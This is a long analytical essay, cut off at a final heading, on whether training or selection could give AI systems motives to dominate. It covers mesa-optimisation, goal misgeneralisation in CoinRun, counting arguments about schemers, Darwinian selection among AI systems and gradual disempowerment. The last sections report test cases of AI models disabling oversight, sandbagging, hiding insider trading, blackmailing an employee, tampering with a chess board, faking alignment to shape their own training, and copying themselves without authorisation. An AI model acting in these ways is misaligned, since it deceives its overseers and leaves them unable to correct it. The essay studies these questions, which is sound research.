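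Researchers disagree about how much the order of assembly matters for neural networks. In *Scheming AIs*, a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) gives wheels as an example of something evolution may be unable to reach by small steps, though wheels might also be a handicap in many natural environments. He cites work by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that ordinary training sometimes gives much the same result as drawing networks at random until one fits the data. In that case the order would hardly matter, but Carlsmith guesses that it does matter.

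One difference between evolution and training supports the defenders' case. DNA has to specify a whole brain indirectly, which creates pressure for compact designs, and a general ability to work out good actions is more compact than many separate instincts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this pressure might favour general-purpose planners, and note that ordinary training lacks it because gradient descent sets the parameters directly.

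### Learned optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues asked whether training might produce a planner that nobody had programmed. They distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. An optimiser, in their sense, searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective it represents. The best chess programs do this because programmers wrote the search. Learned optimisation, which the paper calls "mesa-optimization", would occur if gradient descent produced a network that searched in this way because searching helped with the task. The programmers would have specified the training score but not the objective inside the network.

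The paper gives humans as an example of planners whose goals differ from what the process that produced them selected for. Evolution favoured brains that spread their owners' genes, but people tend not to care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny, but it does show that a selection process can produce such planners.

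Their main reason for expecting training to favour search is that real tasks vary so much. They set this out in a toy model with $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation comes up uses $f(x)$ of them, and the $N$ situations have to share the rest. Each situation then receives

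$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. Take some invented numbers, with $P$ equal to 1,000 and each bit of search costing 20 bits of training. With 5 situations, a network with no search receives 200 bits for each, while one with a 10-bit search receives only 170. With 100 situations, the network without search receives 10 bits for each and the one with it receives 18. Search pays as soon as there are more than 20 situations.

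The model assumes that a search procedure takes the same effort to build however varied the tasks are, and it doesn't cover what the search would be for. Hubinger and colleagues also note that developers could make such a search less likely to emerge by restricting each system to a narrow range of tasks or penalising networks that take a long time to run. In 2019 they were certain that no existing system had produced a dangerous optimiser.

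If the paper is right about varied tasks, premise 4 needs a much stronger claim than its defenders usually make. Training would only have to select for success at many kinds of work, not for domination, to produce a planner, and the planner's objective could be anything that led to good results in training. The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its score would be the same either way.

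### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced real cases of this confusion. Goal misgeneralisation means that a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, the video game in Krakovna and Kramar's example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle unseen levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a single coin, which is the only source of reward.

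Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with only the screen's pixels as input. In every level, a coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

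Because coins often lie in the agent's path, picking one up doesn't prove that the agent was seeking it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary remedy, but this measurement doesn't depend on it.

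An agent whose goal was to reach the end wall would behave much like one whose goal was only to move right. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Training had therefore produced two different mistaken targets in one system, since the critic gave high estimates for being at the wall while the agent's actions took it past the wall.

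The researchers also needed a way to tell a mistaken goal from a plain breakdown. Their formal test compares how likely a goal-seeking agent and an arbitrary set of reflexes would each be to produce the observed behaviour. On a small grid, the test gave a 99.99 percent probability of goal-seeking to routes that led to the goal's old position, and about 7 percent to routes that mostly wandered. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so the claim that the CoinRun agent had a goal rests on its observed behaviour.

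The mistake was easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues put coins in random places in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere. But developers can do this only if they know which coincidence in the training data to remove, and in CoinRun the researchers had created the coincidence themselves.

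Another game in Langosco and colleagues' paper bears more directly on the dispute about motives. The agent moved through a maze collecting keys and using them to open chests, but it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. The agent had begun to pursue a means for its own sake, which fits the definition of a drive, and nobody had designed it to do so. A system whose training tasks nearly always went better with more money or computing power might come to pursue those for their own sake in the same way,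 though pursuing keys in a game is very different from that.

These experiments refute the strong reading of premise 3, that a process never produces purposeful behaviour its operators didn't intend. They are much weaker evidence about takeover. The complicated part of the CoinRun agent's behaviour was getting past the obstacles, which its designers wanted. The unintended part was simpler than the goal it replaced. The game contained no rivals and nobody to control, so the agent could not have displayed a motive to dominate. Langosco and colleagues also say that their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimisation. A set of reflexes such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would have produced much the same behaviour.

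### Counting the possible goals

The CoinRun agent's unintended goal became obvious as soon as somebody moved the coin. Carlsmith was worried about systems whose goals would stay hidden. By a schemer, he means an AI that performs well in training because doing so will help it, or other AIs, to gain power later. It has to understand that it is in training and care about something beyond its current task. Whether such a system wants to calculate digits of pi or make paperclips, it would perform well and wait, because its developers would change it if it performed badly.

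This is instrumental convergence applied to training, and it leads to what Carlsmith and others call a counting argument. A wide variety of long-term goals would make a schemer behave well, while a goal that makes a system behave well without scheming has to be quite specific, because it must match what the developers reward. Many more schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so without other information, one should take the possibility of getting a schemer seriously. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 percent that developers would get a schemer if they used standard methods on long real-world tasks to train a system with coherent goals, an understanding of its situation and somewhat more than human ability.

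He didn't put the figure higher because schemers face several disadvantages. They have to reason about when to behave and when to defect, which may hurt their performance. Behaving well might not protect their goals, since training could keep changing them anyway. And until a system understands its situation, it will seek power openly, so developers can penalise it for doing so.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples has never seen the other 99,999,008 problems. There is one way to get all of those right, and there are vastly more ways to get the 992 examples right and nearly everything else wrong. If counting were a good guide, the network would memorise its examples and fail on the rest, but in practice networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.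 Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks are possible by deliberately training some that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 percent on new data.

According to Belrose and Pope, counting works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. It doesn't work for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never stand on a corner. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point with Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle about how likely a random straight line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the two ends of the line at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the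 line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the method, and the same is true for a random goal.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this reasoning to an argument popular with creationists. They count the possible sequences of a protein, note that hardly any work, and conclude that nothing could have found the working ones at random. This argument leaves out selection. The comparison should trouble both sides, because anyone who reassures the public that a complex motive could never arise in a machine by luck makes the same kind of mistake by leaving out training.

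The parody works against a bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers. A network that has merely memorised its examples will fail on new ones, so developers can detect it by testing it on them. A schemer would pass that test, because it has the same reason to do well on new examples as on old ones.

Commenters on the essay tried to repair the counting argument by weighting each possibility by how readily training finds it. Simple rules correspond to many more parameter settings than complicated ones, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. The commenters disagreed about what it predicts for schemers. One argued that "have some goal or other" is a simpler specification than "have the goal of being helpful", and that a capable schemer could do well in training with almost any goal. That commenter accepted that deception takes more computation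 than honesty, and Carlsmith thinks this extra computation probably outweighs any advantage in simplicity. Another commenter pointed to the agent trained with the coin placed randomly in 2 percent of levels. A huge number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. They briefly give a few positive reasons, such as that networks favour rules whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. Neither their estimate nor Carlsmith's rests on a measurement. To settle the matter, it is much more important to know which goals training favours than how many goals are dangerous. An example from the discussion under *Counting Arguments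 in AI Safety* illustrates this. Of all the DNA that could produce an organism as clever as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, but legs are common anyway because selection favours them.

### Squirrels and flattery

Yudkowsky now thinks training favours whatever is easiest to build. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) explain this with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel that stored nuts to have descendants would need to understand winter, food and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winter long before their brains were capable of that, so they evolved a compulsion to hoard. Human taste similarly relies on sweetness, which used to be a good sign of nourishment but now leads people to junk food.

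Yudkowsky and Soares expect that gradient descent will also settle on whatever mechanism improves results soonest. They think AI systems would end up with drives that match their developers' wishes only until the systems have more intelligence and more options. In the worst case, a superintelligence would pursue something that looks pointless to people and kill everyone as a side effect. Yudkowsky's view has changed considerably since 2001, when he predicted that selecting programs by their test scores would probably produce an AI that wanted to solve whatever problem it was given. He now expects machines to acquire strange drives by accident, though still not human ones.

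*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers an extended metaphor about evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. That seems fair to the prediction that AI goals will be utterly alien, but less fair to the claim that training can produce mistaken proxies, which the CoinRun experiments tested and confirmed. The supplement's main example from current systems is that chatbots flatter their users, sometimes enough to harm people at risk of psychosis. Developers didn't want this, but their training had often rewarded flattery, so the example is much better evidence that training produces unintended goals than that it produces unpredictable ones. If most proxies are this close to what training rewarded, developers can look for them in advance.

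The comparison with squirrels is also imperfect. Evolution gave squirrels an instinct because they had no concept of descendants that could serve as a goal. Carlsmith notes that humans likewise had no concept of genetic fitness for most of their evolutionary history, whereas a sufficiently advanced network will already have the concepts it needs for any of the goals in question. Training could then attach the network's motives directly to honesty or human welfare. But the same network also has the concept of whatever makes a person press the thumbs-up button, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a goal based on that concept fits the training data equally well.

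### How much determination a useful system needs

A system with a mistaken goal is not very dangerous unless it pursues the goal with some determination. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards an outcome without consistently maximising anything. Every real system is a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical object can perform, but some are much weaker than others. A weak one might forecast business conditions and make strategic plans for Walmart without ever considering using nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because it would have learned to behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, and such people don't do that.

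Grace doubts that commercial pressure leads much beyond this. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers are as hard to control as the pessimists believe, they will cause smaller problems first, and customers will have a reason to buy tamer systems.

She is also unconvinced by Omohundro's expectation that inconsistent systems will make their preferences consistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, and corrects this by valuing the two equally, its preferences will still be circular.

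Belrose and Pope add that even a system with an explicit search may not behave like a determined agent. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Giving the second network more plans to choose from would turn up plans that happen to fool it, such as cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating, rather than lead the planner to blackmail the hospital's managers. The example is convincing for this design, in which every plan comes from a model of what hospitals ordinarily do, but less so for a system that has learned by trial and error which plans succeed.

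These doubts are hard to weigh because, as Grace acknowledges, nobody knows how much determination a takeover would require. They are probably somewhat less persuasive than they were in 2022, because companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and a system does better at such tasks if it can get around obstacles.

### Motives copied from human writing

Grace also suspects that AI systems will end up with values quite close to human ones, because networks are good at copying. Programs that generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose, and a network that learned her values that well might act on them better than she does. However, a face generator produces the kind of image it saw in training, and the CoinRun agent was reliable in conditions like those of its training too. An accurate copy of human motives would also include the ones that Pinker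 attributes to despots.

Training might therefore produce dangerous motives by copying them from human writing, which is full of ambition, revenge and fear of death. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network might be unable to predict human behaviour without something like human judgment, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". A network with that machinery could reuse it to make its own decisions. They thought this might happen even in tasks that don't explicitly involve people, as long as people generated the data.

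This possibility gets round premise 3 without contradicting it. Natural selection built the desire to dominate in human beings, who wrote about it, and gradient descent can copy it from their writing into a language model that did not itself evolve. Yudkowsky gave an early, comic version of the idea in 2001, in which a young AI might find "punch back" in its memories of human literature.

Defenders can answer that a system can imitate a goal without pursuing it. A novelist can write a convincing tyrant without wanting to rule anybody, and a network that has just completed a usurper's speech will then complete a recipe equally well. A character that lasts only as long as the text doesn't keep finding new ways to reach the same outcome.

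The answer works well for a program that only produces text, and less well for one that can act. A system with access to a company's accounts might behave like an ambitious manager during a task, and try another way to get control of a budget after somebody blocks its first attempt. It would make little difference to the company whether the system wanted the budget or was only imitating a person who did. How long the imitation lasts still matters, because if it ends with the task, the system can't hold on to power afterwards unless it has arranged for something else to do so.

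Belrose and Pope can't easily use the distinction between imitation and pursuit, because they regard a goal as just a way of summarising patterns in behaviour. On their view, imitating a power-seeker thoroughly enough is seeking power. They draw the hopeful conclusion that one can predict an AI's goals by studying the behaviour in its training data. But they accept that the data may contain contradictory patterns, and that nobody yet knows which will become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

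Human writing contains restraint as well as ambition. Most people never try to seize power over others, and a network that copied their motives would also copy loyalty, shame and affection. Grace observes that even particularly evil people mostly do nothing very terrible, because it isn't in their interests, although she expects incentives to restrain a more capable creature less. An AI system could therefore pick up a motive to dominate by copying people, but copying would not make it the strongest motive. Later training could weaken it, or strengthen it if acting on it happened to raise the system's score.

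Inspecting the network might show whether it has a motive or only describes one. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they found that the CoinRun critic put no value on the coin, but their network was small and they knew exactly what to look for. For larger systems, Hubinger and colleagues warned that researchers could not see enough of a network's workings, or define an optimiser precisely enough, to tell whether they had found one.

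## From 2023: natural selection among AI systems, and harm without a plan

Most critics of the adaptation argument deny that a dangerous motive needs an evolutionary history. In his 2023 paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks instead agreed that natural selection produces selfish creatures and argued that it will act on AI systems too. He therefore disputed premise 4, which says that no process has selected AI systems for domination, but not premise 3. He was describing selection that happens when companies and armies copy some systems and abandon others, not the training of a single network.

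### Selection without DNA

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. They will differ in their goals and planning ability because customers will adapt them to different jobs. New versions will resemble old ones because developers modify existing systems, and reuse the same designs and data even when they train from scratch. And users will adopt some systems more widely than others.

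Hendrycks expects competition to spread AI systems with fewer constraints and give them more power. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a less scrupulous rival tells its own AI not to get caught, the rival's system has all the options of the first and a few more. It will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Managers check the AI's decisions carefully at first, but stop after months without a correction, and later give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back fall behind their competitors.

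Self-preservation could spread in the same way. Suppose two systems do the same job, but one is easy to switch off and the other is so entangled in daily operations that it would be a nuisance to remove. People are more likely to remove the first, even though neither wants to survive. By "selfish" Hendrycks means only behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat it, is selfish in this sense without intending anything.

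Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1 percent of the AI assistants in use are hard to remove, and companies keep or copy these 5 percent more often than the others each time they review their software. After $n$ reviews, the ratio of hard-to-remove assistants to easy ones is

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.05^{\,n},$$

which reaches 1 after about 94 reviews. That would take almost a century with yearly reviews but less than two years with weekly ones. Hendrycks stresses that what matters is the number of generations, and AI generations could be very short.

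Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would extend it to humans. Animals help relatives because they share genes, and AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to people. Animals also help partners who can return the favour, and people might have little to offer an AI far more capable than they are. He puts more hope in better training objectives, in something like an artificial conscience, and in institutions that restrain selfish systems.

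### Dogs and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich gave the fullest reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows.

They rely on a framework by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether they have specialised reproductive cells, whether small changes usually have small effects on success, and whether success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Slime moulds are a marginal case because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest. Empires grow at one another's expense but don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses copy themselves without varying.

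AI development also differs greatly from standard natural selection. Most animals inherit traits from one or two parents, whereas AI companies borrow ideas from all their competitors. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small variations to accumulate. The biggest difference, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that people with some foresight decide which systems to keep. This matters more than where the variation comes from, since a breeder can steer evolution even when the variation is random.

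Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating, which produced many meek, obedient breeds. All of Lewontin's conditions held, because the dogs varied, puppies resembled their parents, and some dogs left more offspring than others. Yet the result was the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes his definition of natural selection partway through. He uses a broad definition, which includes dog breeding, to show that AI systems will undergo natural selection, but his conclusion about selfishness applies only to blind selection, in which nobody is choosing.

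The invented assistants illustrate their point. If developers find and withdraw 10 percent of the hard-to-remove ones at every review, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, each time, and those assistants eventually disappear. Lewontin's conditions hold in both versions of the example, so the conditions don't even determine whether hard-to-remove assistants become more or less common.

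Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when the two philosophers wrote, since people decided which systems to develop and release. They think domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to attack, and an army could likewise select the AI that is best at killing.

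They also deny that market competition must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete on safety, and the security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. They acknowledge that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor, and that its developers don't understand how it works inside. But they point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although their crops, particularly potatoes, sometimes turned poisonous.

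The dog example succeeds against Hendrycks's general inference, but the comparison with airlines is less reassuring. Passengers choose the airline and die if the plane crashes, so their preferences push towards safety. A bank that buys a trading system may lose very little if the system harms everybody else. Human control does rule out blind selection for survival, but the poisonous potatoes show that breeders can control reproduction completely and still get traits they didn't want. Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that toxicity in a potato is a much simpler trait than an instinct to dominate.

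Another objection is that an intelligent AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish. They know of no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it, as a Darwinian explanation would require. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't apply to the schemer Carlsmith describes, which could get its hidden goal from training. Boudry and Friederich say they are leaving such cases aside.

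The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if humans lost control of AI reproduction. Systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. After many generations, blind selection could produce systems that want to dominate and resist being switched off, which they consider a grave danger. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight for control of the factory that builds more robots. They add that superintelligent systems would probably design their own successors rather than leave them to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but not necessarily safer for people.

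### Evolvable AI

In 2026 two Hungarian biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the feral scenario may be getting close. They define "evolvable AI" as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

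Software can evolve blindly. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry acknowledges in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such experiments have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. Nobody wrote these behaviours into the programs, so they arose by accident in the sense that nobody intended them. They also came from selection, as premise 3 predicts.

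The three researchers think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits like fur colour or milk, which had little effect on whether people could control them, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, and humans control animals through superior intelligence. Boudry answers that decades of improvement have made chess programs far better than grandmasters but no harder to control. But running a business, unlike playing chess, takes abilities that could also help a system escape control. Boudry is right that having these abilities doesn't give a system a motive to use them that way.

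They also object that nobody controls AI reproduction centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its parameters, and may select for skill at evading filters or holding users' attention. Boudry replies that dog breeding was never centralised either, and that breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. He accepts that criminals could breed harmful systems, but compares these criminals to tobacco companies that design addictive cigarettes, because the harm still comes from human intentions. This is a fair defence of premise 3, which allows for deliberate design. It gives less support to the claim in premise 4 that nobody will design dangerous motives into AI, since a criminal or an army might.

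In July 2026 the journal published a short commentary by Boudry and a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. *Reply to Boudry* argues that even careful breeding can fail, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. The arithmetic supports this. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. Customers who then give it a million tasks should expect about ten failures. Boudry answers that judging by behaviour was normal in all breeding until recently. That is true, but a dog that turns on its owner does limited damage, so breeders could learn from such cases without risking a catastrophe.

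Boudry also objects to the researchers' use of the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. He thinks the same principle held back nuclear power and so caused tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which brings him closer to the researchers on policy. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they ask for "absolute and complete" central human control of AI reproduction. That would be hard to achieve for models that anyone can already download.

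### What researchers have measured

Müller and colleagues cite two preprints as evidence that the danger is near. They say the 2025 preprint shows that AI systems can replicate themselves without explicit prompting, and the 2026 preprint shows that models can copy themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws in the machines that host them. These results bear directly on whether people can keep control of copying but, as Müller and colleagues say, the ability to self-copy did not come from evolution. Exact copying also produces no variation for selection to work on, which is why Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases. An AI agent might supply the variation by rewriting its own instructions or tools, but selection would still need many generations outside human control.

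The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, comes closer to evolution but is not feral. The system keeps an archive of programs that write code, picks one, and has a language model produce a modified version. It then tests the new version's programming ability, and a higher score makes that version more likely to be picked for modification later. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that the designers chose the tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot, so they still decide what succeeds. Both descriptions seem right. The agents vary and inherit changes, including changes that make them better at modifying themselves, but a program that was good only at avoiding deletion would be no more likely to be picked.

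Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument for the opposite trend, that competition is driving companies towards better alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. These scores are some evidence that developers select for obedience, though such tests can't easily distinguish an obedient system from one that has learned to pass them. Neither Boudry nor the three researchers' reply cites a measurement showing that selfish traits have become more common over successive generations of AI systems in use. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds, and they propose a risk assessment that covers the whole system around a model.

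### Trying to stamp out a feral system

If AI systems escaped, efforts to remove them could make matters worse. Müller and colleagues expect imperfect controls on evolving AI to favour systems that can evade those controls, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a few of the hard-to-remove assistants in the example are also hard to detect. At each review, the developers' withdrawals reduce the visible ones by 5.5 percent relative to ordinary assistants, while the hidden ones keep gaining 5 percent.

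Boudry agrees, and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral through an accident or a malicious release. He expects a long contest rather than the end of the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He would use obedient AI systems to hunt the feral ones.

The comparison with parasites only partly holds, however. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, which limits how deadly a successful parasite can be. Feral AI would depend on people only as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the computers. Boudry himself mentions a less comforting precedent, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction. He answers that people, unlike those animals, would have intelligent defenders, because they would have AI on their side. His forecast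 therefore depends on the domesticated systems staying loyal and roughly as capable as the feral ones.

### Harm without intelligence or intent

Premise 1, that takeover requires a motive to dominate and a long, coordinated course of action, is also open to question. A catastrophe in general requires neither. LeCun had pointed out in 2019, for a different purpose, that a virus can kill a person far cleverer than itself. According to a Hungarian newspaper report, Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar kutatók szerint hamarosan megjelenhet az evolúcióra képes mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), Szathmáry and his colleagues make this point with rabies, a virus that manipulates the mammals it infects although it has no brain. They conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Since AI systems and people use some of the same resources, a system that reproduced efficiently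 enough would sooner or later take resources that people need to live.

Rabies shows that harmful manipulation needs no intelligence, but the virus's effect on its hosts evolved through selection, as did the habits of locusts and rats. A defender of the argument can therefore accept every example from biology and keep premise 3. Pathogens and pests do show that something can do us enormous damage without wanting power over us or being able to plan.

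A plague also isn't a takeover, because it doesn't take control of a country even if it kills most of the population. To challenge premise 1 as it stands, critics need a case in which humans lose control even though no AI is trying to take it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe such a case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. If AI systems take over most of this work, the institutions will have less reason to look after people. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others, as when companies that no longer need many workers use their money to influence the law.

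No AI in this scenario has to deceive anybody or resist shutdown. Suppose two banks employ people to check the loans their AI systems approve, and the bank with lower costs wins customers from the other. Each bank does better by dropping the checks, whatever its rival does. Once both have dropped them, neither has an advantage, and nobody at either bank understands who gets a loan or why. The AI systems may have done what the banks asked. Hendrycks describes the same gradual withdrawal of supervision but expects it to favour selfish systems, whereas the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require the systems to be selfish.

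People might still be able to correct the problem, because they would own the companies and have the vote, and a slow change would give them time to notice and pass laws. LeCun relied on this kind of correction in 2019. But voters' influence depends partly on the state's need for their taxes and labour, so their ability to correct the problem could shrink as the problem grew. States funded by oil are often less accountable to their citizens than states funded by taxes, which supports the argument, though Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a healthy democracy. The mechanism is believable, but any claim about how far it would go is a forecast about institutions, and the oil states suggest that the extent would vary by country.

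Defenders of the adaptation argument can accept all this and still claim, more narrowly, that no AI system will deliberately seize power unless selection or design has given it the motive. Plagues and careless banks are not counterexamples to that claim. Boudry already argues roughly this when he warns that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to. Zador and LeCun could also fall back on the narrower claim without much difficulty, because their article was about the Terminator. LeCun could not defend his claim about explicit design this way, because it covers every kind of threat to humanity's existence.

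Even the narrower claim doesn't cover every takeover. Suppose the hard-to-remove assistants have spread until they run the power grid, the banks and the food supply, and most people now want them gone but can't remove them without causing a famine. AI systems would then have lasting control against people's will, although none had ever tried to get it.

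## From 2024: unrequested goal-directed behaviour in tests and real incidents

Until about 2024, people arguing over AI motives had to rely on evidence from animals, thought experiments and small game-playing agents. Since then companies have built language models that can run programs, send emails and work for days. Researchers have watched some of them deceive people, resist shutdown and, in July 2026, break into another company's computers. The adaptation argument seems to make such behaviour unlikely, though none of it arose by chance, because all these systems had gone through an enormous amount of training. The cases differ in how much of the motive came from the instructions.

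### Tests in which the prompt supplied the goal

In one widely discussed test, researchers told a language model to do a job, such as making public transport more efficient, and to succeed at all costs because nothing else mattered. The model then came across information showing that its developers wanted something different and that it could take an unethical step, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes took the step. The researchers called this "in-context scheming" and reported that five leading models were capable of it.

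*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this test and others like it for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one, a model whose stated goal was to advance mathematics did worse on questions after learning that it would not go into use if it got more than half of them right. In another, a model managing shares under pressure from its boss acted on an insider tip and sometimes hid this from the boss. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in June 2025, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed that employee.

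Agents playing chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, occasionally changed the position on the board in their favour, especially when the researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play. Boudry had pointed out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. A language model told to win at chess is more like Omohundro's robot than those programs, because it can act on the computer as well as on the board.

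These results support Omohundro's and Bostrom's objection to premise 2, because a system with no evolved motive found harmful ways to pursue an ordinary goal. They are much weaker evidence against premise 4. Defenders of the adaptation argument ask where a machine would get a lasting goal that nobody gave it, but in the transport test the researchers gave the system its goal and told it that nothing else mattered. A human employee who took that instruction literally might also behave badly.

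In one experiment that comes closer to what the defenders doubt, researchers told a model that its developers would retrain it to be more compliant if it refused harmful requests. Summerfield and colleagues cite this as a report of a model choosing its answers to influence its own training, as Carlsmith's schemer would. The model's reluctance to help with harm presumably came from earlier training rather than the prompt. But developers had instilled that reluctance on purpose, so only the model's way of protecting it was unintended.

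### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

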